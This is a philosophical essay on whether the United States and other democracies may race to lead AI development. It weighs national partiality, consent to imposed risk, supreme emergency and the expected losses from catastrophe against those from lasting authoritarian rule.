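The United States and China have begun to test whether they can cooperate on AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Talks do not limit what either country may build, but a regular channel is useful even before there is an agreement, because each side's main problem in a trust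 dilemma is not knowing what the other will do.

### What proponents can reply

Proponents can say that the alternatives to a lead, such as deterrence, are worse. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the major powers threaten to disable any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, first by sabotage and cyberattack and only as a last resort by force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find this promising in some respects but admit that it could fail badly. If companies learned to protect their data centers from hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left, and a government might fire them because it misjudged what a data center was doing. Better algorithms would also eventually let developers work without giant data centers, so deterrence would only delay superintelligence.

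This supports Amodei's refusal to rely on deterrence. But if he is right to doubt that nuclear deterrence would survive powerful AI, racing is also more dangerous, because a rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a strong reason to act early.

Another reply is that nobody could verify a treaty. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy, and arms-control inspections have worked under those conditions. Both conditions seem doubtful now that the companies with the most advanced AI sell much of it to ordinary customers from the same data centers.

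Large clusters of chips are easy to find, so inspectors could probably enforce limits on the biggest training runs for some years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect enforcement to get harder as algorithms improve, and they note that inspections could expose secrets. They want sanctions severe enough to make cheating unattractive, but say few concrete proposals exist.

Some cooperation does not require inspections. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet accident. Rendall and his co-authors likewise recommend sharing methods for controlling AI, since no country gains if its rival loses control. A democracy could do this and keep its lead, as long as the shared methods did not also make its rival's AI much more capable.

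The strongest reply is that holding a lead does not require racing. Most arguments against racing do not apply directly to Anthropic's plan to slow China without hurrying American developers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a country can keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. The models by Armstrong and Roussel and their colleagues suggest that close contests are the most dangerous, so a clear lead could make both sides safer.

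Racing can still provoke China, because China cannot easily tell a lead held for safety from one held for domination. Export controls look the same in either case. To help China see the difference, the American government could say how large a lead it needs, how it would use the time, and on what terms it would stop trying to extend the lead.

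## May a nation put outsiders at risk for its own sake?

Suppose the critics of racing are wrong about the national interest, and racing to powerful AI would leave Americans safer than any alternative. Only 343 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people live in the United States, so a catastrophe that killed everyone would still kill about 23 foreigners for every American, and those foreigners have no vote on whether America races.

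Loyalty to America might justify putting outsiders at risk. Parents spend money on their own children that would do more good elsewhere, and hardly anyone blames them. Whether loyalty justifies the risk depends on what people who say democracies must lead are loyal to, and on how much risk to others that loyalty can justify.

### Country, system and values

Someone who argues that democracies must lead AI development may be loyal to her country, to democracy as a political system, or to the values democracy embodies, such as personal freedom and a say in one's own government. These loyalties usually lead to the same policy, so speakers rarely have to choose between them, but they can conflict. If the United States stopped being a democracy while France and Japan remained democracies, someone loyal to the country would still want America ahead, but someone loyal to the system would want France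 or Japan to overtake it. If an international body with no elected parliament could protect everyone's freedom better than competing states could, someone loyal to the values would support that body, and someone loyal to the system might not.

In his 1984 lecture *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre separated loyalty to a country from loyalty to the ideals it claims to serve. During the First World War, the sociologist Max Weber supported Germany as the defender of culture, and Émile Durkheim supported France as the defender of civilization. MacIntyre did not think either man gave a patriot's reason, because their reasons apply to anybody. If France really was defending civilization, Germans had reason to support it too.

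The philosopher Jeff McMahan reaches a similar result in *The Limits of National Partiality* through a dilemma. If a nation's qualities are admirable only by its own standards, they are a weak reason to favor its people. If they are admirable by anyone's standards, outsiders have the same reason to favor the nation's people as those people have to favor one another.

An appeal to democratic values is impartial, even when a patriot makes it, so it can persuade a Chinese dissident or a Brazilian, while "America first" cannot. But an impartial appeal has to take everyone's interests into account. A speaker who cites freedom as the reason for an American lead therefore has to show that the policy is good for people in general, including the people it endangers abroad.

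Someone may be loyal to a democratic system for the impartial reason that it tends to produce freedom and good government. Or she may think, as Amodei does, that people have a right to govern themselves even if autocrats would govern better. But Indonesians have this right as much as Americans do. If it is wrong for Beijing to rule Indonesians without their consent, it is at least doubtful that Washington may decide on its own how large a risk of extinction Indonesians should face.

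One objection is that democracies don't give foreigners a vote on interest rates or farm subsidies, even though these affect them. Government would be impossible if everyone affected by a decision had to approve it. But most policies affect foreigners less than citizens, and foreigners can usually adapt to them. Human extinction would affect foreigners as much as citizens, and nobody could adapt to it.

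### Who lives in a democracy

The word "democracies" covers fewer people than it suggests. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, rates 179 countries every year using the judgments of scholars and local experts. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give these figures for the end of 2025:

| Group | People | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
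| United States | 343 million | 4% |
| Liberal democracies | 0.6 billion | 7% |
| All democracies | 2.2 billion | 26% |
| Autocracies | 6 billion | 74% |

A country counts as an electoral democracy if its elections are free and fair and its people can speak and organize. A liberal democracy also needs effective checks on the executive and equal civil liberties under a strong rule of law. The 7% excludes Americans because the United States has lost its rating as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Including them would raise the share to about 11%.

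Nord and colleagues rate American democracy at its 1965 level. Congress's ability to constrain the president fell the most, losing a third of its score in one year, while the quality of elections held steady. According to Particle News' *V-Dem 2026 Report Finds Unprecedented US Democratic Decline Under Trump*, the country dropped from 20th to 51st in the world ranking and is now classed as an electoral democracy.

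Such ratings depend on expert judgment, and reasonable people dispute them. Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit use different criteria. Pew Research Center (2026) compared all three and also reports an American decline on several indicators.

The rating gives someone loyal to the United States as a country no reason to change her view of who should lead in AI, but it does give one to someone loyal to liberal democracy, because the country with the best chance of leading is no longer clearly a liberal democracy. Someone with that loyalty should want American leadership to depend on the health of American democracy, or want other democracies to share control of the technology.

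She may find this hard to see. In *The Limits of Loyalty* (2007), the philosopher Simon Keller argued that patriots tend to believe good things about their country because it is theirs, and to hide that reason from themselves. On his account, people who don't share an American's loyalty need to check the American's confidence that American power is good for the world. An institute in Gothenburg provides one such check, though Swedes have loyalties too.

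### How much partiality allows

Most people think that parents should favor their own children, and that favoring one's own race is wrong. In *The justification of national partiality* (1997), Thomas Hurka asks which of these national partiality resembles more. He argues that partiality is appropriate among people who share a history of doing good together. Families have such a history, and so do citizens who built a public health service, though their ties are looser. On this view, a nation may favor its own people to some degree.

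McMahan gives less weight to what fellow citizens have in common. He cites experiments in which researchers told people that they belonged to a group that overestimates the number of dots on a screen, and they favored other members even when the claim was false. A warm feeling toward one's group is therefore poor evidence of a good reason to favor it. He finds better reasons in fair play toward people who have cooperated with you, and in gratitude to the nation for its language, culture and institutions.

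These reasons support some partiality, but he thinks they support less of it as one moves from helping people to harming them:

- A parent may buy her child an expensive present, even if the money would do more good for poorer children.
- She may save her own child from death when she could have saved two strangers instead.
- She may not kill an innocent child to save two of her own who need transplants.

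McMahan expects stricter limits on national partiality than on parental partiality, because the bond between fellow citizens is weaker than that between parent and child.

*The bounds of nationalism* (Pogge, 1996) separates caring more about the welfare of one's compatriots ("common nationalism") from caring more about the justice of one's own state ("lofty nationalism"). Thomas Pogge argues that both have limited scope. In his later work on global poverty, he relied on a ranking of duties he took to be common sense. In this ranking, if the stakes are equal, the duty not to harm others unduly comes first, whoever they are, and only duties to help grow weaker as one moves from relatives to foreigners.

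A policy of leading in AI includes both withholding benefits from outsiders and exposing them to harm. When the United States refuses to sell advanced chips to China, it mostly withholds a benefit, and partiality toward one's own country can justify a lot of that. Partiality justifies much less when American developers build a system that might kill people in Nigeria, because the developers themselves would be causing the harm. A person can therefore accept export controls on grounds of national loyalty and still reject a hurried training run.

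Even withholding a benefit can be wrong when lives depend on it. Gadomski, Beaton and colleagues (2021) studied governments' hoarding of vaccines and medicines during the COVID-19 pandemic. They concluded that the hoarding went too far, and that arguments for national partiality justify putting compatriots first in a crisis only if this does not violate human rights or deepen other people's deprivation.

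McMahan's transplant case is an imperfect match for AI, because the parent kills on purpose and uses the death to save her children. AI developers do not need anyone to die, and they would cause a catastrophe by accident, which most people judge less severely. A father driving his injured daughter to the hospital may reasonably go a little over the speed limit, which slightly endangers pedestrians, but he may not drive through a crowd. So partiality can justify imposing some risk on strangers, and how much depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A 1% risk, which many people would call small in other settings, means 82 million expected deaths when the harm is human extinction.

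Jeremy Davis's *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* (2021) offers proponents a way to resist these limits. Some philosophers argue that if you could not kill to defend a compatriot in peacetime, shared nationality cannot justify killing in war. Davis replies that some relationships give reasons for partiality only in particular contexts, so a reason that is absent in peacetime might exist in war. Proponents could argue that competition over AI is another such context. But war sets a nation against an enemy, and most of the people an AI race endangers belong to neither side. Proponents who claim that the threat is grave enough to suspend the usual limits are appealing to what philosophers call supreme emergency, and they need to defend that claim separately.

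MacIntyre's patriot would resist more directly. MacIntyre accepted that patriotism might require supporting a national undertaking that was not in the best interests of mankind, and he conceded that this makes patriotism a permanent source of moral danger. He thought liberal impartiality was dangerous too, because it weakens the bonds that hold a community together and make people willing to defend it. This is the most candid defense of putting outsiders at risk for the nation's sake, but American officials could hardly offer it to Brazilians, because it gives Brazilians no reason to accept the danger.

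### Why the law protects foreigners more

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, points out that international law often forbids a state to harm foreigners in ways that it may harm its own citizens. A state may draft its citizens into the army but not foreigners who live abroad, and it may let factory fumes or a dam harm its own people but not people across the border. This conflicts with the usual assumption that a government owes its own citizens better treatment than it owes foreigners.

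Goodin's nuclear example is the closest to AI. When he wrote, American law capped the liability of a civilian reactor's operators at $560 million for an accident. If the Fermi reactor near Detroit had melted down and contaminated Canada, international law would not have recognized the cap on damages owed to Canadians. Congress could limit the rights of Americans who lived with the risk of nuclear power, since they also got the electricity and elected Congress, but it had no such authority over Canadians.

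Goodin suggests that this pattern makes sense if we think of a state as a society for mutual benefit, whose members accept burdens in return for advantages. On this view, outsiders should not carry the burdens because they get none of the advantages. He then criticizes this picture, partly because it is hard to say who belongs to the society. But the legal pattern is a problem for the appeal to national loyalty whatever explains it, because it implies that an American government has a better claim to risk American lives than Canadian ones.

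### What different weights imply

Someone might reject all these distinctions between helping and harming, and count an American life for more than a foreign one in every decision. They could then calculate how large the benefit of racing would have to be to justify it.

Suppose that racing adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies, and that only Americans benefit from racing. There are about 23 foreigners for each American, so for every point of risk an American bears, foreigners together bear 23. If all lives count equally, racing is worthwhile only if it benefits each American as much as removing a 24% chance of death would. If an American counts ten times as much as a foreigner, the foreigners' 23 points count as 2.3, and the benefit has to match only the removal of a 3.3% chance of death. The last column assumes that everyone in the world's democracies benefits and gets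 the extra weight.

| Weight on each beneficiary's life | Benefit required if only Americans gain | Benefit required if all people in democracies gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (impartial) | 24% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 12% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 1.0% |

When only Americans gain, the case for racing depends mostly on the extra weight given to American lives. A weight of ten is very high, since it means letting nine foreigners die to save one American. Here it would apply to harms that Americans cause, and McMahan and Pogge allow the least partiality for those. Racing is much easier to defend in the last column, but that column assumes that the benefits reach the 1.9 billion people who live in democracies other than the United States.

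The calculation leaves out any benefit to people in autocracies. If an American lead protects them too, the required benefit falls further, and the case no longer depends on partiality. That possibility has to be tested against what outsiders have agreed to, or could reasonably agree to.

### Consent and a fair share

France tested nuclear weapons in the air above French Polynesia from 1966 to 1974 because it considered the tests necessary for its national defense. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over the fallout. France said the doses were harmless. Australia replied in part that it had the right to decide whether its people should receive radiation from another country's weapons. The court told France to avoid depositing fallout on the two countries while the case was pending, but France kept testing that summer. It then announced that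 it would move its tests underground, and the court closed the case without ruling on whether the tests were lawful.

Australia objected that France had imposed the risk from fallout without asking. This complaint did not depend on proving that the fallout would kill many people. Any country that AI developers elsewhere put at risk can make the same complaint, though the danger is harder to measure than fallout.

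Requiring everyone's consent would go too far, since a single objector could then forbid driving. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed instead that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic can meet this standard, because drivers endanger one another and all get to drive, but a factory that poisons a village and sends its profits elsewhere does not.

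American AI development more easily qualifies as an equitable system of risk-taking for Americans than for anyone else. They get the jobs, the tax revenue and most of the protection, and they can vote out a government that allows too much risk. Polls can show whether Americans accept the danger, but a majority of them cannot consent for people in Kenya. Kenyans use American AI too, and it may bring them better medicine and teaching. Whether the system is equitable for them depends on how much they benefit and whether they can insist on their share.

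Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) gives a more exact test. Contractualists ask whether a policy could be justified to each person separately, so small gains to many people can't be added up to outweigh a grave loss to one. Ordinary social risks then seem hard to justify, because nearly every large project kills somebody. Frick responds by considering each person's prospects at the time of the decision.

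In one of Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so about a thousand children will die if it is used. Frick thinks doctors may use the second vaccine, because it gives each child better prospects.

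A race to powerful AI could pass this test if it improved the prospects of each person it endangered. If it raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point and lowered the chance of lasting authoritarian dominance by five, it would be a good bet for anyone who thinks living under such dominance would be more than a fifth as bad as dying. A journalist in Taipei may well think so. A farmer whose government is already authoritarian may expect much less to change for him, and he can fairly object that the race worsens his prospects to improve someone else's. The result therefore depends heavily on how bad such dominance would be and on who makes the estimate.

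Frick adds that even if a policy looks like a good bet for everybody at the start, it must also be justifiable to each person at every later stage. Otherwise a state could hold a lottery to choose people for deadly medical experiments, on the grounds that the research improves everyone's prospects before the draw. The person chosen can still refuse. By the same reasoning, if tests show that a new model is much more dangerous than its developer expected, the earlier estimate no longer justifies continuing.

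### Do outsiders gain from a democratic lead?

Proponents can reply that outsiders would be in more danger if China led instead. This argument is impartial, and if its estimates of the danger are right, it succeeds without any appeal to loyalty.

The estimates have to compare the danger a Kenyan faces with an American lead to the danger she faces without one. If America keeps its lead by withholding chips, it may reduce that danger, but if it does so by hurrying, it probably increases the danger.

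Amodei's proposed coalition is meant to spread the gains beyond its founders. In the June essay, he suggests that members bring the benefits of AI to developing countries and coordinate their approval of medicines, so that drugs developed with AI reach patients sooner. He also wants them to test models under compatible standards. Good standards would protect people in countries that never joined.

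He can add that the coalition is open to any country willing to meet its standards. But this does little to establish consent, for three reasons:

- Governments join, and people don't. Most of the world's population lives in autocracies, whose rulers may refuse to give up AI-powered repression. Their subjects would lose the benefits through no choice of their own.
- The coalition would apply pressure. Amodei wants it to become "less and less attractive to be outside it". A country that joins to escape a penalty has agreed to less than one that joins freely.
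- The danger does not stop at the coalition's borders. A country that stays out for good reasons still faces the risks that members create.

Withholding chips to put pressure on a surveillance state may be defensible. Countries often deny trade privileges to governments that abuse their people, and a state that wants chips for mass surveillance has no right to buy them. But this does not justify endangering the state's citizens.

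### The view from outside both blocs

India, Indonesia and Pakistan together have about two billion people, nearly as many as all the world's democracies. V-Dem classes all three as autocracies, a label many Indians would reject. None of them leads in AI, and none is simply an ally of Washington or Beijing. A coalition that relied on V-Dem's ratings would exclude India from the start, and if it ignored them, it would have to explain which standards it was using.

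Jordan Ryan argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026) that Amodei's plan neglects developing countries. He welcomes the proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but notes that the developing world appears in Amodei's essay only as a recipient of benefits the coalition might choose to share. Many of these countries are also among the most vulnerable, with hospitals that cannot absorb a sudden wave of patients, power and water systems with weak cyberdefenses, and economies that may depend on a few digital platforms. An engineered pandemic would probably kill a larger share of people there than in the countries that built the AI.

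Ryan's second criticism concerns whether the plan would work. Inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in rival states, and governments are more likely to obey rules they helped write. He points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which its designers meant for rivals as well as friends. He wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to be at the center of setting standards for testing and reporting, and a body with authority beyond any single coalition to certify the most dangerous systems.

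The nuclear precedent supports Ryan only in part. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons and asked everyone else to renounce them, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. Non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the five did not keep the promise. But the treaty did offer them something in return, and it provides for inspections and for review conferences where they can press their complaint. Ryan concedes that verification is harder for biology and software, and that the United States rejected an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. He concludes that governments should start designing inspections early.

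Ryan writes on behalf of these countries, and their governments do not all want the same thing. Some worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about catastrophe, and may welcome cheap models from either side. Their clearest common demand is a place in the discussion. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, open to every member state. The next month, the American delegate told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. It reasonably feared that autocracies would use such control to weaken free speech or slow their rivals. But a government that refuses shared control cannot treat outsiders' silence as consent.

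The philosopher Bascara argues that a country may give special weight to its own economic well-being only if it is an oppressed developing nation in an unjust world order, much as liberation movements may favor their own members. On that view, if any country may put outsiders at risk for its own people, Kenya has a better claim to do so than the United States. Yet few Americans would accept a dangerous Kenyan AI program on those grounds.

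### When a nation could justify the risk

A country may sometimes put outsiders at risk for its own sake, as it does when it flies aircraft over their territory or runs a nuclear plant near a border. For a risk of global catastrophe, the arguments about harm and consent support five conditions:

1. The country has no safer way to get the same protection.
2. The policy improves the prospects of the people it endangers, or at least does not make them worse, given what those people care about.
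3. Outsiders share in the benefits under terms they can enforce, so that the share does not depend on goodwill.
4. Countries that bear the risk can see the safety tests and help to decide what result would stop the work.
5. The country would accept the same risk from another country in the same position.

Within these limits, a nation can still favor its own people by building the data centers at home, giving its own companies the first contracts and keeping most of the profits.

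Export controls come closest to meeting the conditions, since they mainly withhold a benefit, though they may provoke China. Amodei's coalition would make some progress on sharing benefits, and his system of outside testing could help with the fourth condition if members shared the results with other countries and let them help set the thresholds. His essay does not propose this. A sprint that skips tests to save time fails the first condition unless running the tests would leave the country unprotected, and Alexander's estimate that basic safety rules would shorten America's lead by less than a week makes that hard to believe.

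The last condition is a good check on the others because it removes loyalty from the judgment. If India were ahead, its leaders might announce that they would accept a 1% risk of human extinction so that India would never again live under a foreign power. India has historical reasons for that fear. An American who thinks his own country may run such a risk should be able to say what India would have to show him before he agreed that it may do the same.

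## Is authoritarian rule bad enough to risk human survival?

A leader who would accept a 1% risk of human extinction to keep foreigners from ruling his country thinks foreign rule is bad enough to justify that risk. The claim that democracies must lead AI development depends on a similar judgment if staying ahead makes a catastrophe more likely.

The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" expressed the view that death was preferable to Communist rule. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and his co-authors quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

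### Hook against Russell

In 1958 the philosophers Sidney Hook and Bertrand Russell debated in *The New Leader*, an American magazine, whether resisting Communist rule justified risking human survival. Russell wanted the West and the Soviet Union to disarm under inspection. If the Soviet Union refused, he thought the West should give up its nuclear weapons alone, even if Communists came to dominate the world. Hook, a former Marxist, replied that Western values did not put survival above everything else, because life is worth having only for its quality.

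In *Has Man a Future?* (1961), Russell argued that the American revolutionary Patrick Henry could sensibly ask for liberty or death because his death might help other people win their liberty, but that a nuclear war could not bring anyone liberty. Even Herman Kahn, a strategist who thought such a war justifiable in some circumstances, expected it to end at best in "disaster socialism". Russell also objected that the war would kill people in neutral countries, who had no part in the quarrel.

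His main argument was that even if Communism was as bad as its worst enemies believed, people could eventually reform it or sweep it away, as they had done with dreadful tyrannies before. "While men continue to exist, improvement is possible," he wrote. He thought the same argument should persuade a Stalinist who preferred extinction to a capitalist victory.

Hook (1962) restated his position in *Partisan Review*, writing that people's freedom to choose their own way of life and refuse tyranny was at stake, as it had been in the war against Hitler. He argued that the West did not have to choose between nuclear war and surrender, because the balance of terror could continue until both sides disarmed under controls. He also warned that the West might end up both Red and dead.

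Hook answered Russell's argument about time. The resistance to Hitler took place while other countries were still free or hostile to him. A Communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, he argued, could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or face immediate destruction. Tyranny might then last much longer than it had in the past.

Both men were also judging odds, and Russell's judgment had changed. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, found that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war against the Soviet Union soon after the Second World War. Only America had nuclear weapons then, so a war was much less likely to end civilization.

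Hook's two warnings apply to AI with little change. A democracy that held back from developing powerful AI could be dominated by a rival and then suffer a catastrophe anyway if the rival lost control of its AI. Russell's point about Patrick Henry applies less well, because a race to powerful AI could end with the democracies ahead and everybody alive. His argument about time depends on whether people could still overthrow a tyranny that had powerful AI.

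### Threatening harm and building something harmful

Deterrence is a closer parallel to AI development than nuclear war is, because a government that adopts deterrence hopes the disaster will never happen. The political theorist Michael Walzer reluctantly accepted it. "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it", he wrote, in a passage Hendrickson quotes in *In Defense of Realism*.

Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that a government could be right to intend nuclear retaliation, because the intention prevents an attack, even though carrying it out would be wrong. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez disagreed in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that a government that means its threat has already resolved to kill innocent people if deterrence fails, and that this intention is wrong whatever good it achieves. They concluded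 that the West had to give up its deterrent even if Soviet domination would probably follow.

AI developers do not intend to kill anyone, even conditionally, so this objection does not apply to them. Kavka's defense does not apply either, because it depends on a government never having to carry out a threat that works. Developers who succeed will have built the dangerous system, which might then cause a catastrophe that nobody intended.

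Accidental war is the better nuclear comparison. Russell wrote that American radar had mistaken flocks of wild birds, and at least once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and that bombers had set off before anyone discovered the mistake. He thought such a mistake was unlikely to start a war in any given month but almost certain to start one eventually.

In *Missiles and Morals* (1982), the philosopher Douglas Lackey compared the expected harm of different nuclear policies and concluded that unilateral nuclear disarmament would cause the least. It might make a Soviet strike more likely, but a one-sided strike would kill far fewer people than a full exchange. Another philosopher, Robert Goodin, thought nobody could know the odds of nuclear war well enough to gamble on them. In *Nuclear Disarmament as a Moral Certainty* (1985), he preferred disarmament because a country without nuclear weapons cannot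 take part in a nuclear exchange.

Lackey's method applies directly to AI, but Goodin's argument applies only to a halt that everyone joins, because one side alone could cause an AI catastrophe. If American developers stopped, a Chinese developer could still lose control of its own system.

### Supreme emergency

Walzer also offered a general account of when a community may break its deepest moral rules to save itself. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he held that armies may never target civilians, with an exception for what Winston Churchill had called a "supreme emergency". According to Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Walzer set two conditions:

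1. The danger is imminent. It has to be present and real, and so close that leaders have no other way to meet it. Fear of a future danger is not enough.
2. The danger is "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Defeat would have to mean something like massacre on a large scale, which rules out most wars.

Walzer's example is Britain's bombing of German cities. He thought it justifiable from 1940, when Britain seemed to stand alone against the Nazis, until 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Germany had suffered its first setbacks. He thought the exception no longer applied after that, although the bombing continued.

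Proponents of a democratic lead fear a danger that could meet the second condition. A regime that ruled most of the world, used AI to crush dissent and could not be overthrown would threaten "our deepest values and our collective survival", to use Walzer's definition, which *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (2009) quotes. Much of what Anthropic's May paper warns about, such as Chinese influence over poorer countries' AI markets, is less grave, and most countries have lived with rivals' influence without suspending their moral rules.

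The first condition is harder to meet. Anthropic itself estimated that America was ahead, and China is not visibly racing to build superintelligence. The danger is a forecast of what China could do with AI that nobody has built yet. Other means are also available, including the export controls that Anthropic recommends.

Proponents can object that Walzer's condition of imminent danger suits bombers better than AI. Data centers and chip factories take years to build, so the last chance to prevent a Chinese lead may come long before the danger looks imminent. This objection is serious, but it loosens the condition so that a government may act on a forecast. Governments have used the same reasoning to justify preventive war, and Beijing could use it to justify attacking American data centers. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers whether a society's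 enemies could also invoke the doctrine.

The doctrine has also drawn objections as an account of war. Bellamy makes four:

- It contradicts Walzer's own theory, which gives civilians rights that a calculation of benefits cannot override.
- It weakens the most important limit on how armies fight.
- Its main example is partly fictional. Britain had substantial help from Australia, Canada and India in 1940, and had options besides bombing cities. Walzer admitted that he was conducting a thought experiment.
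- It is bad strategy, because armies win by attacking the enemy's forces.

Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer's exception as very narrow and consistent with the value Walzer places on political community. Both sides of this debate should worry proponents of racing, since Bellamy denies that the exception exists and Lund's defense depends on its being narrow. The historical objection is especially relevant to AI because a plea of emergency depends on the claim that nothing else would work, and people under pressure tend to accept that claim too easily.

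Proponents could say they don't need the exception, because it covers deliberate attacks on innocent people and developers would harm people only by accident. But Walzer did not think good intentions were enough to justify unintended harm. He required armies to actively try to save civilian lives, even if this put their own soldiers at greater risk. For a developer or a government, the equivalent would be accepting delay and lost revenue to make a system safer for strangers, which is hard to do in a race.

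The doctrine is also harder to apply to dangers from AI itself. *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* questions whether Walzer's version covers dangers without a hostile agent, such as pandemics and earthquakes. An AI system that escaped control by accident would fall between that kind of danger and a hostile enemy. It would be odd, though, to let a country suspend its rules to avoid domination by China but not to avoid extinction, which is at least as horrifying.

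### The break-even rule

Walzer's conditions identify the circumstances in which the comparison is worth making, but a government that faces two dangers also has to decide which policy leaves it better off. The usual method is expected loss, which multiplies how bad each outcome would be by its probability and adds the results. Racing lowers the expected loss only if

(fall in the chance of lasting authoritarian dominance) × (its badness) > (rise in the chance of catastrophe) × (its badness).

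As a made-up example, suppose that racing cuts the chance of lasting authoritarian dominance from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10%. In percentage points, the cut is twice as large as the increase, so racing is the better choice only if such dominance is more than half as bad as catastrophe.

A small change in one probability can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that catastrophe has a badness of 100 and authoritarian dominance a badness of 60. If holding back carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of dominance, its expected loss is 5 plus 12, or 17. If racing carries a 10% chance of each, its expected loss is 10 plus 6, or 16, so racing is slightly better. But if racing carries a 12% chance of catastrophe, its expected loss is 18, and holding back is better. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within two percentage points.

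The table changes the first example in one respect at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of dominance | Chance of catastrophe | Racing pays only if dominance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 20% → 10% | 5% → 10% | more than 0.5 times as bad |
| Racing is much more dangerous | 20% → 10% | 5% → 20% | more than 1.5 times as bad |
| Racing does less to prevent dominance | 20% → 15% | 5% → 10% | as bad or worse |
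| A rival is likely to cause a catastrophe anyway | 20% → 10% | 8% → 10% | more than 0.2 times as bad |

Proponents' case is strongest in the last row. If Chinese developers are careless, as Anthropic suggests, holding back does not avoid the danger, and racing adds little to it. The row above it reflects the view of critics who think that a lead is easy to lose or that China would not use one to dominate the world. Racing that provoked China to race too would raise the chance of catastrophe and might not lower the chance of dominance.

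It is easy to misapply the rule by counting only foreign dictators or by changing what "catastrophe" means partway through. A coup in Washington would also be a form of lasting authoritarian dominance, so if a race made one more likely, that risk would have to be added to the total. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill 100 million people, about 1.2% of humanity, or do comparable harm. A person could reasonably think permanent world tyranny worse than that and still think it much less bad than extinction.

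### Whether AI could make tyranny permanent

How bad authoritarian dominance would be depends mostly on how long it would last. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), economist Bryan Caplan argued that earlier totalitarian regimes had weakened mainly because new leaders did not share the founders' faith and because freer, richer countries showed people an alternative. A world government would have no outside rivals, and new technology might help it choose loyal successors or keep a dictator alive. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

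The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), counts a dystopia from which humanity can never recover as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction, because both destroy humanity's long-term potential. AI makes it clearer how such a dystopia could arise, because it could free rulers from depending on human enforcers. Rendall and his co-authors oppose racing, but they consider it reasonable to fear that superintelligence could enable enduring totalitarian rule.

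Russell replied that tyrannies end, and events since 1961 mostly support him. He complained in his book that the West was friendly with the dictatorships in Portugal and Spain. Portugal's fell in 1974, and Spain held free elections in 1977. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, after 69 years.

The way these regimes ended is less reassuring. Army officers overthrew the Portuguese dictatorship, which an army of obedient machines would not do. Spain and Portugal also had democratic neighbors to imitate. People have usually been able to get rid of tyrannies that depended on human cooperation, but there is no historical example of a tyranny that could do without it.

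A regime would have to be extremely stable to be permanent. One with a 1% chance of ending each year has about an even chance of lasting 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly chance of ending below 0.07%. AI would have to protect the regime from coups, succession disputes and the regime's own mistakes, and remain loyal the whole time. A government that could not control its AI would risk losing power to it, which counts as a catastrophe in this comparison.

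A tyranny that eventually ended would be far less bad than extinction. Most people alive today live in autocracies, and few of them would rather be dead. Suppose that a permanent AI tyranny would be 0.9 times as bad as extinction, and one that ended within a few generations 0.05 times as bad. Dominance would then be more than half as bad as extinction, on average, only if its chance of being permanent were above about 53%. People who accept the first example's chances could therefore disagree about racing only because they disagree about how likely dominance is to be permanent.

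The comparison also depends on how much future generations matter. Extinction kills everyone alive and prevents all later lives. If lives under permanent tyranny would still be worth living, extinction is the greater loss, and it also removes any chance that things improve. If those lives would be worse than not existing, permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction, especially if one counts many future people. Most people under authoritarian rule have had lives worth living, but people in Nazi and Soviet camps had reason to fear a life worse than not existing.

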